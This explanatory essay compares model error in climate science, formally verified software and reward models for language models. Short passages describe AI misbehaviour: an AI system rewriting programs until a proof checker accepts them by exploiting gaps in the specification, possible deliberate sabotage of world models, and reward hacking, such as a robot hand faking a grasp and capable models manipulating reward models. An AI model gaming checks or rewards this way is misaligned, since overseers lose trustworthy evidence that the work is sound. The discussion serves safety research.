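Modern climate models divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculate winds, currents, ice and clouds. Their climate sensitivity results from these calculations instead of being set as an input. About every seven years, research centers around the world run their models on the same inputs in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the results in its reports.

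Adding detail to the models did not make their estimates of sensitivity agree more closely. In CMIP6, the round that began around 2019, 18% of the models had a sensitivity above 5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. A review of other evidence had narrowed the likely range to between 2.6 and 4.1°C. Clouds are the main source of the disagreement. They are much smaller than a grid cell, so modelers represent them with approximate formulas. In *Cloud Feedback Uncertainty in the Equatorial Pacific Across CMIP6 Models*, Hill, Finney and Zelinka (2025) call clouds' response to warming the largest uncertainty in estimates of sensitivity.

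Many of the hot models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that scientists tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. One was CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity above 5°C, which produced an ice age far colder than the geological evidence allows. Jiang Zhu and colleagues (2022) traced most of the excess cooling to the model's treatment of clouds, including an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles. Correcting this lowered the sensitivity to about 4°C. Comparing the model with a very different climate had exposed a structural error that the modelers could find in the code.

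### Tuning and compensating errors

Recent warming alone is a weaker test, partly because modelers already know how much warming has occurred. They tune uncertain parameters until the simulated climate looks realistic, and even those who don't tune to the warming trend have usually seen it.

A good fit can hide a model's errors, as two hypothetical models illustrate. Suppose greenhouse gases have added a forcing of 3.5 so far, and nobody knows exactly how much of this aerosols have offset.

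| | Model L | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per unit of forcing (°C) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Aerosol forcing today | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total forcing today | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Warming so far (°C) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing reaches 5.5 and the air is clean (°C) | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Both models reproduce the past exactly, but their projections differ by half. A tuned model can combine too much sensitivity with too much aerosol cooling, or too little of each. O'Hagan's machine had the same problem, because the data could not separate efficiency from friction. The NASA model described in *Climate simulations for 1880-2003 with GISS modelE* matched the observed warming reasonably well, but the paper warned against inferring that scientists knew the sensitivity equally well.

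Aerosols and clouds, however, affect some regions more than others. Most pollution comes from the northern hemisphere. In the high-sensitivity CMIP6 models, clouds hold back warming there much more than climate records show, according to climatechange.ie's *High end of climate sensitivity in new climate models*. Comparing the hemispheres therefore reveals errors that cancel in the global average.

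### Weighting the models

The IPCC used to give each climate model equal weight when averaging their results, a practice known as model democracy. This worked tolerably while the spread of the models matched the other evidence. But many models share code, so several may be nearly the same model, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

One common scheme gives model i a weight proportional to

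exp(−(Dᵢ/a)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/b)²)),

where Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from another model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. Two identical models each get half the weight that one would get alone. A model at distance a from the observations gets 37% of the weight of a perfect one, and at distance 2a it gets 2%. The analyst has to choose a and b, and a small a leaves a handful of models in control of the result.

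For its 2021 report, the IPCC combined results from three studies that weighted models by their fit to observed warming with results from a simple model tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the unweighted CMIP6 average. Carbon Brief's guest authors propose dropping every model whose transient climate response (TCR) lies outside 1.4 to 2.2°C, a simpler method that removes about 40% of the models and gives nearly the same result. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the remaining models match the warming rate since 1970. This match is only partly reassuring. It is not an out-of-sample test, because the TCR range itself depends partly on observed warming.

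Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to the filter in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. There is a good case for keeping hot models for some uses. The evidence leaves about a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C, and a city planning flood defenses may care most about that possibility. A hot model may also simulate regional rainfall better than cooler models do. The filter's proponents accept much of this. They recommend hot models for studying extreme risks, and for other purposes suggest comparing all models at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each reaches it.

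A more disputed method is the emergent constraint. Researchers look for a quantity observable today that correlates with future warming across the models, then use its observed value to choose among them. The clearest success involves snow. Models in which melting snow strongly increases the absorption of sunlight each spring also show a strong increase from snowmelt under long-term warming, and satellites can measure the spring effect. The physical link is plain because the same snow melts in both cases.

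Climate sensitivity is harder to estimate. In 2018 Peter Cox and colleagues used year-to-year swings in global temperature to estimate a likely range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. Critics replied that some of those swings were responses to forcing rather than natural variability, so the result depended on how the analyst removed the trend. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020), a review of the method, cites this exchange and a study by Manuel Schlund and colleagues, who retested 11 constraints, derived mostly from older models, on CMIP6 and found that most of the relationships weakened.

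Chance correlations may explain some of that. With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.36 is significant at the 5% level, and about 50 of 1,000 unrelated quantities would pass that test. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019) raises the deeper objection that the usual calculation assumes the real world lies on the same line as the models and leaves out the possibility that all of them share an error. How far to trust a constraint then depends mostly on the physical argument for it.

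### The tropical Pacific

The models share at least one apparent error. Since about 1980 the western tropical Pacific has warmed while parts of the east have cooled, but most models warm the east at least as much as the west. *Remote Influences of Land Surface Temperature and their Implications* (2026) reports that a recent American model, CM4X, generally fails to reproduce the observed trends, with only a few of its ten runs cooling in the southeastern tropical Pacific. The model also warms the land slightly too fast, which may push its ocean toward the observed pattern. Correcting that fault could therefore make the mismatch worse.

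The pattern affects the whole planet because cool water in the eastern Pacific favors low clouds, which reflect sunlight. If the east starts to warm faster, the clouds will thin and λ, which the simple equation treats as constant, will fall. An estimate of sensitivity from the past few decades could therefore be too low. Work presented at a 2026 EGU conference session, *Climate Sensitivity, Radiative Feedbacks, and the Pattern Effect*, combines evidence from past climates with the historical record and finds that allowing for such patterns narrows the range of sensitivity.

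Nobody has settled whether the mismatch is structural. The NASA paper had already found too much tropical Pacific warming in its simulation up to 2003, and suggested that natural variability could account for it. That explanation becomes less likely the longer the trend lasts. Wrong inputs could also explain the mismatch. Fan, Paynter and colleagues (2026), in *New CMIP7 Forcing Updates Impact Regional but Not Global Earth Radiation Budget*, found that newer input data changed regional trends in the energy budget but not the global trend. *Perturbing the surface energy balance to emulate the historical pattern* (2025) argues for studying the possible causes one at a time, because full models have too many interacting parts to disentangle.

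### The record temperatures since 2023

No year before 2023 was more than 1.3°C warmer than the late 19th century, according to The Independent's *Global temperatures to stay alarmingly high through 2026*, and 2024 reached 1.55°C. The World Meteorological Organization reported in November that the first nine months of 2026 averaged 1.47°C (Financial Express' *A hotter planet, a stronger El Nino* (2026)). By then, a very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, had developed. El Niño usually adds 0.1 to 0.2°C to a year's temperature, so it explains only part of the recent heat. Meteorological Technology International's *Global warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 as heat accumulation hits record rate* puts human-caused warming at about 0.27°C per decade and reports that the planet's energy imbalance has doubled in recent decades.

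In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) attribute the heat to high climate sensitivity. They think growing aerosol cooling masked this sensitivity between 1970 and 2005, which would make the real world resemble Model H. Others give more weight to aerosols. Early results from a comparison of model runs suggest that China's cuts in air pollution played a key role in recent warming (CMIP, 2026).

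Cleaner air could in principle help distinguish Model L from Model H, because removing all aerosols adds 0.2°C in Model L and 0.9°C in Model H. In practice, scientists would need to know how much the aerosol forcing has changed, which was uncertain to begin with, and El Niño also affects temperatures over a few years. Even a record in 2026 would be weak evidence for Hansen's view. At the end of July, Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026) used past temperatures and El Niño forecasts to estimate about a two-in-three chance that 2026 would be the second-warmest year, behind 2024, with a new record accounting for most of the remaining chance.

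So far, observed temperatures have stayed within the range of the models' projections. RealClimate's update found that long-term trends in the CMIP5 models, which date from about 2011, still fit the observations well. The CMIP6 projections used measured inputs only up to 2014, so some of their recent errors may come from outdated assumptions about pollution. The next round, CMIP7, has measured inputs up to 2021 (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, 2026). Modelers were presenting its first results in November 2026 (EERIE, *All things CMIP7*, 2026).

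### Why the projections held up

Forecasting one global average made the task easier because many regional errors cancel out. The warming so far has also been small enough for a straight line to describe the climate's response well.

The projections also held up partly because carbon dioxide absorbs the same infrared radiation whatever anyone predicts, whereas workers and firms changed their behavior when they came to expect inflation. People do respond to climate forecasts, but their response changes the emissions that a model takes as input. Dingley and colleagues report that the highest emissions scenario of CMIP6 has become implausible, partly because of climate policy and cheaper renewable energy. A projection based on that scenario will probably turn out too warm even if the model's physics is perfect.

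No one searches for actions that exploit the climate models' errors, the way a trader may search for positions whose risk a bank's model understates. Governments mostly use climate projections to decide how far to cut emissions. Deeper cuts keep the planet closer to conditions in which scientists have already checked the physics, whereas the agronomist's search for the best harvest led away from the measured conditions.

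## Verified software: proofs about a model of the machine

Climate scientists can only estimate how far their models are from the real climate. Software engineers can sometimes do better, because a program is a precise text and they can prove theorems about it. Formal verification means writing these proofs so that a computer can check each step. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof can cover every possible input.

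Engineers write a specification of what the program should do, and a formal model of the program and whatever it relies on, such as the network, the disk and the processor. They then prove that every behavior the model allows satisfies the specification. Like a theorem about ideal agents, the result holds only for things that fit the assumptions. Engineers can find out whether a real disk behaves like the one in the model only by observing it.

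Binary search is a small example. To find a name in a sorted list, a program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. If the remaining entries run from position a to position b, the middle one is (a + b)/2, rounded down, which is easy to prove lies between a and b. Jon Bentley proved a program of this kind correct in a well-known programming book of the 1980s. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, reported that it failed on very long lists. The proof treats a and b as ordinary whole numbers, but a standard Java integer wraps around to negative values after 2,147,483,647. If a is 1.5 billion and b is 2 billion, the computed middle is −397,483,648. The bug had survived for about nine years because few programs searched lists of more than a billion entries.

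### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages get lost and machines crash. The rules for keeping them consistent are called the protocol, and programmers often make mistakes in implementing it. By 2017 researchers had built prototypes with machine-checked proofs that the code followed its protocol. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of them: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

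The researchers found 16 bugs in the three systems. They read the code and documentation, wrote test cases, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems.

| | Specification | Verification tools | Interface to unverified code | Verified protocol |
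|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The interface is a thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the operating system. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. If a packet arrived twice, a server applied the old update again on top of newer ones, and a user could see a reply without the message it answered. Verdi erased the saved copy of its data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroyed both. Another Verdi bug appeared in code generated from the verified part. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory and crashed the server that was bringing it up to date. The function was logically correct, but the proof did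 not account for memory.

The worst bug in the tools was in IronFleet's build program. It read the verifier's output only up to the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. After a crash, the build program accepted any program, correct or not. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code so that the server no longer recognized repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification, because the specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and had never meant to guarantee that property. Chapar's specification error was simpler, a check in a client program that could never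 fail.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs. This is the study's best evidence for verification, but protocol bugs were also rare in the four widely used unverified systems they sampled, making up only 12 of 555 bug reports. Many of the other reports concerned features that the prototypes lacked, such as management tools. Among bugs in communication, recovery, logging and the protocol itself, which are closer to what the prototypes contained, the protocol accounted for 12 of 58. At that rate, a set of 11 bugs, the number found in the interface, would include no protocol bugs about 8% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation because the search was deliberate and because the proofs mean that a bug in verified code can survive only if a matching flaw in the specification or the tools hides it.

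### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a faulty one can introduce errors into a program that has been proved correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith generates only programs with a single correct output, so a disagreement reveals a bug even if nobody knows what that output should be. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

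They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof for most of its translation steps. They found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified part that first reads the program. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction has 16 bits for a number, so it cannot hold anything below −32,768, but CompCert generated one containing −44,432. The developers had left this limit out of the model because they assumed the next tool in the chain would reject such numbers, as it did in this case.

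CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the unverified part. By early 2011 Yang and colleagues had tested the compiler for about six years of processor time, and Csmith could no longer find any wrong code in the development version. That is a strong result for the features Csmith covered, but Csmith did not yet generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion. Bug counts also exaggerate CompCert's advantage, because GCC and LLVM do more and Yang and colleagues concentrated on them. The location of the bugs is more informative than their number, because Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages.

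Random testing remained useful to CompCert's developers. In a reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, one of them says that Csmith helped validate the formal description of C itself. Csmith also found cases that the developers had missed when they added larger integers and that made the compiler stop with an internal error. These errors do not contradict the proof, which covers only programs that CompCert successfully translates.

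### Testing the assumptions one at a time

One way to look for such bugs is to list what the proof assumes at its boundary and test each assumption separately. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that does this. For Verdi, they connected small test programs directly to the interface code, leaving out the verified part, and checked whether messages and saved logs came through intact.

| Assumption | How it failed | Test |
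|---|---|---|
| Each packet arrives once | Chapar applied an old update twice | Duplicate packets on purpose |
| A disk write happens completely or not at all | Verdi could not restart after a half-written log entry | Cut writes short |
| The specification requires all the intended behavior | IronFleet still passed without its check for repeated requests | Disable parts of the code and rerun the proof |
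| The verifier rejects wrong programs | IronFleet's build tool accepted everything after a crash | Give it a false statement to prove |

Such tests can have high statistical power because the tester can cause rare events instead of waiting for them. If a network duplicates one packet in a million, an ordinary test with 10,000 packets has about a 1% chance of including a duplicate, but a tool that duplicates packets deliberately can produce one immediately. A bank cannot test its risk model this way because it cannot create a market crash.

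The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs and misses three, including Verdi's memory problem. Fonseca and colleagues designed it after finding the bugs, so this is not an out-of-sample test. The toolkit tests only the assumptions that someone thought to include.

Many projects verify only the design, which leaves more to test. Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, has a formal specification, but most Raft implementations have no proof that they follow it. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026), published by Antithesis, which sells software testing, describes bugs introduced in turning the specification into working code.

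### A processor model without time

An effect that the model leaves out entirely is harder to deal with. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. Its developers first verified it in 2009, and in 2013 they added a proof that it stops information from passing between programs it is supposed to keep apart. Their model of the processor described the values that instructions produce but not how long the instructions take, and the developers stated that the proof did not cover leaks through timing.

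The Spectre attack, published in January 2018, showed how serious such leaks could be. A program may check that a position lies within a list before reading the entry there. Many processors predict that the check will succeed, start reading and using the entry before the check finishes, and discard the work if the prediction was wrong. In the abstract model, the discarded work has no effect. On the real processor, it may have loaded data into the cache, a small and fast memory, and which data it loaded can depend on a secret value. An attacker can then time a series of memory reads. Reads from the cache are much faster than reads from main memory, so the fast one reveals the secret.

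The theorem about seL4 remained true, but the leaks it did not cover were now easier to exploit. In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues added a mechanism to seL4 that clears or divides up caches and similar hardware when the kernel switches between programs. To test it, they had one program try to signal to another through timing and measured how much information got through. The mechanism closed most of the channels they tried, but some remained because the processor gave the kernel no way to clear the hidden state behind them.

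### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems that act in the physical world. A world model would describe mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable. Before each action, a verifier would have to prove that the action met the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation was below some limit. The AI system could remain opaque, because the proof could be about its output.

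The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank these models partly by how well people can check them. An opaque simulator trained on data ranks low. A machine-learned set of causal models ranks higher, because developers could test whether it gives enough weight to models scientists have proposed. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher still, and models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank above those. A single system could combine a strict model of its own sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

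The looser models would set limits on behavior without predicting it. Suppose a self-driving car and the car in front are both traveling at 30 meters per second. The self-driving car takes 1 second to react and brakes at 6 meters per second squared, so it needs 30 + 75 = 105 meters to stop. If the model allows the driver in front to brake at any rate up to 8 meters per second squared, that car will travel at least 56 meters before it stops. A gap of 49 meters therefore provably prevents a collision, whatever the driver does within that limit. But if the car in front hits a stationary truck and stops almost at once, it exceeds the limit and the guarantee no longer holds. A model that allows for this requires a gap of 105 meters, and other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long.

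Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that no such model will be good enough for the threats that matter most. A tool called PropCheck verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the state of a human body or brain well enough to start an accurate simulation of it. Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

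DNA synthesis is a good test of this dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verified system could refuse to make any sequence whose risk of harm exceeds a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the whole body, and leading researchers in 2022 could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, even if this also ruled out some useful gene therapies. That is a far easier problem, though still beyond current abilities, and it leaves out other routes to harm that Dickson mentions, such as DNA inserted directly into cells. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal, suggests in a comment on Ammann's post that the machine could make only sequences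 on a list approved by a safety board. This is much easier to verify because it leaves the biology to the board. Commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but still thought that more capable AI systems strengthen the case for formal methods.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, though people may trust a precise-looking guarantee more than its assumptions deserve. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to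 cover every plan the AI system might propose. The attacker's model may also be in a form that no human can audit.

A safety proof about an imperfect model can still give a guarantee if the model's error rate is bounded. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 1 in 1,000 guarantees only a 37% chance of safety, while 1 in 100,000 guarantees 99%. The proof does not establish ε. Showing by experiment, with 95% confidence, that ε is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent steps without an error. Those steps must also resemble the situations in which the AI system will act, and a system that searches hard for effective plans may end up in very different ones.

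For this reason the proposal includes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with observations while the system runs, and a simpler backup system that takes over if they differ. Ammann describes a version in which the proof need only cover the next few steps and show that the backup could still bring the system to safety. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on the same post, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a little unfair, because the guarantee always depended on the model, which the monitor checks. But safety then also depends on how quickly the monitor detects an error and whether anyone can undo the damage, so the arrangement is better suited to a power grid than to a virus.

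*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a related problem in self-driving cars. A conventional program can check every planned maneuver for safety, but it relies on a model of the road, built by machine-learned perception, whose accuracy nobody can assure. The paper recommends adding simple guards that have their own models, such as automatic emergency braking for forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Engineers can strongly assure such a guard, though it may sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

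Ammann accepts that guaranteed-safe AI suits well-understood areas such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such areas when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of much more general AI systems when they discuss why it matters. That complaint seems fair. Securing power grids and critical software would still be valuable, but it would not show how to make a general-purpose AI system safe.

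### Proofs written by AI systems

By 2026 AI systems had made proofs far less work to produce. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the language model Claude to examine 123 open-source software libraries, according to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report. Claude turned existing random tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points into these libraries would not cause failures under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. The work also exposed hundreds of hidden bugs, including one in an image decoder that ordinary random tests would be unlikely to find because it appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

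These proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They still depend on a model of the processor and Linux, and they cover only single-threaded programs. Anthropic stressed that the verified software is not free of bugs, because each guarantee holds only for the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

Very long proofs also make the checker more important. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines in the language Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean's checker in several programming languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Yang and colleagues relied on the same idea when they compared compilers. Using several versions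 does not protect against a specification that states the wrong requirement, because every version would check the same specification.

Startups now hope to verify ordinary software in hours or days, where human experts needed years. Clark Barrett, another co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, co-founded one of them, &Truth. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must still specify how a program should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. AI systems can also help draft specifications and world models, but Ammann warns against fully automating that work, because the AI system's mistakes or deliberate sabotage could then enter the world model.

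When proofs are easy to produce, optimizing a program to pass the checker can also exploit gaps in the specification. Fonseca and colleagues point out that bugs in verification tools matter more when the programmer is an adversary. An AI system that rewrites a program until the checker accepts it can cause similar trouble without being hostile, because it may settle on the version that is easiest to prove. In IronFleet, changing only seven lines was enough to remove a safeguard that the specification did not mention.

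## Reward models: how the error grows as an AI system is trained against them

A proof checker needs an exact specification, and nobody has written one for a helpful answer or a good summary. Developers of language models therefore ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same request. A reward model is a neural network trained on many such choices to give any answer a single score.

The usual method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

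P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores 1 point higher than B, people should choose A 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88% of the time. This idealization assumes that everyone has the same taste, and it rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a language model so that its answers score higher on a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as decision-making under model misspecification. A reward model may predict existing human choices well and still be unreliable for the unusual answers that training pushes the language model toward. According to *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, a typical run looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline.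 The answers may become long and confident without becoming more helpful.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurement of this error. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model defined the true score, which made the experiment a kind of closure test. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

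The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

The measure of how far either method had moved from the starting language model was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy. It is the average, over the answers given after optimization, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. If optimization eliminates answers that together had half the starting probability and doubles the probability of each remaining answer, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

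With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The score starts from zero in both cases.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero, which is at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gold score is back to zero and all the benefit of optimization is gone. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and assumes the proxy score rises as 1.2d.

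| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 1.22 | 2.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 4.30 | 1.02 | 3.28 |

The gap widens in every row, even while the gold score is still rising. The gold score would return to zero only at d = 5, which requires choosing from about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move the model much farther from its starting point. Under it, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

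Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then checked it on searches of up to 60,000. The curve predicted the gold scores well.

They also related the constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's kinds of Goodhart effect. Selecting for noise, as in the optimizer's curse, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it never makes the gold score fall if the noise is well-behaved. They therefore attributed the fall, and most of β, to extremal failures, where answers no longer resemble the ones the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β. In a comparison of two language model sizes, the larger model did not make the problem worse.

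The curve for reinforcement learning also describes some methods that train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

How far optimization can safely go depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the peak gold score grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for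 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M, so the experiment hardly distinguishes √(log M) from log M.

The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow as log(pM), where p is the share of the recorded answers that are relevant to a given request. For best-of-n, doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies searching through about twice as many answers. Nobody knows p for a real system, so the rule gives the budget's rate of growth but not its initial size.

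A gold model leaves out part of the problem. Gao and colleagues measured the mismatch between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but people's labels can also differ from what they really want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their gold model would have given the same verdict every time, whereas people disagree and get tired. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so they may have had errors in common that the experiment could not detect. Finally, the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down for AI systems that can, and current systems are far more capable. (Whether training makes a system seek reward as a goal is a separate question.)

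### Why rare errors matter

To keep a language model near its starting point, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true value plus error. It finds that whether the penalty is enough depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

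For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. Training then makes the language model give such an answer once in every 100,000 requests and changes nothing else. Errors above a million average two million, so the average score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is about 0.00015, less than a thousandth of the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so users have gained nothing.

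If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the average error by 20 would take a KL divergence of at least 17.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some language model scores arbitrarily high at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, with no more true value than the original. If error and true value are instead light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the optimal language model grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

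Tests of two open-source reward models, one of them on 16,000 answers from a Llama language model, suggest light tails. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped. In a search for inputs with extreme scores, the best one found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13, as much as choosing from more than a million answers, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

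This is reassuring about the two reward models, but 16,000 ordinary answers provide little information about answers as rare as one in a trillion, and the search may have missed worse cases. Light tails do not prevent an ordinary decline. The theorem also assumes that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on answers that are too long to be good. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but not this problem with long answers.

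### Walls, angles and early stopping

True reward can also fall without any extreme errors. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe an agent's behavior by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Each way of behaving is a point, the possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in which to move.

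A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. The agent starts at x = 0, y = 0. Its proxy reward is y and the true reward is x + y, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 45° apart. The agent moves straight up, and both rewards rise until it reaches a wall, the line y = 10 − x/2, at (0, 10). To gain more y, it has to slide left along the wall, losing two units of x for each unit of y it gains. When it reaches the corner at (−10, 15), the proxy reward has risen from 10 to 15 and the true reward has fallen from 10 to 5.

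The early-stopping rule follows from the angles. Suppose the developer knows only that the true direction is within an angle θ of the proxy direction. A step at an angle φ from the proxy direction cannot reduce the true reward as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. Each new wall turns the path farther from the proxy direction, so the developer should stop when φ + θ first exceeds 90°. In the example, φ is 63° along the wall, so the agent should stop at the wall if θ = 45° but could safely continue if θ = 20°. Because the rule guards against every true direction within θ, it sometimes stops the agent too early. If the true direction had pointed left, moving along the wall would have increased the true reward.

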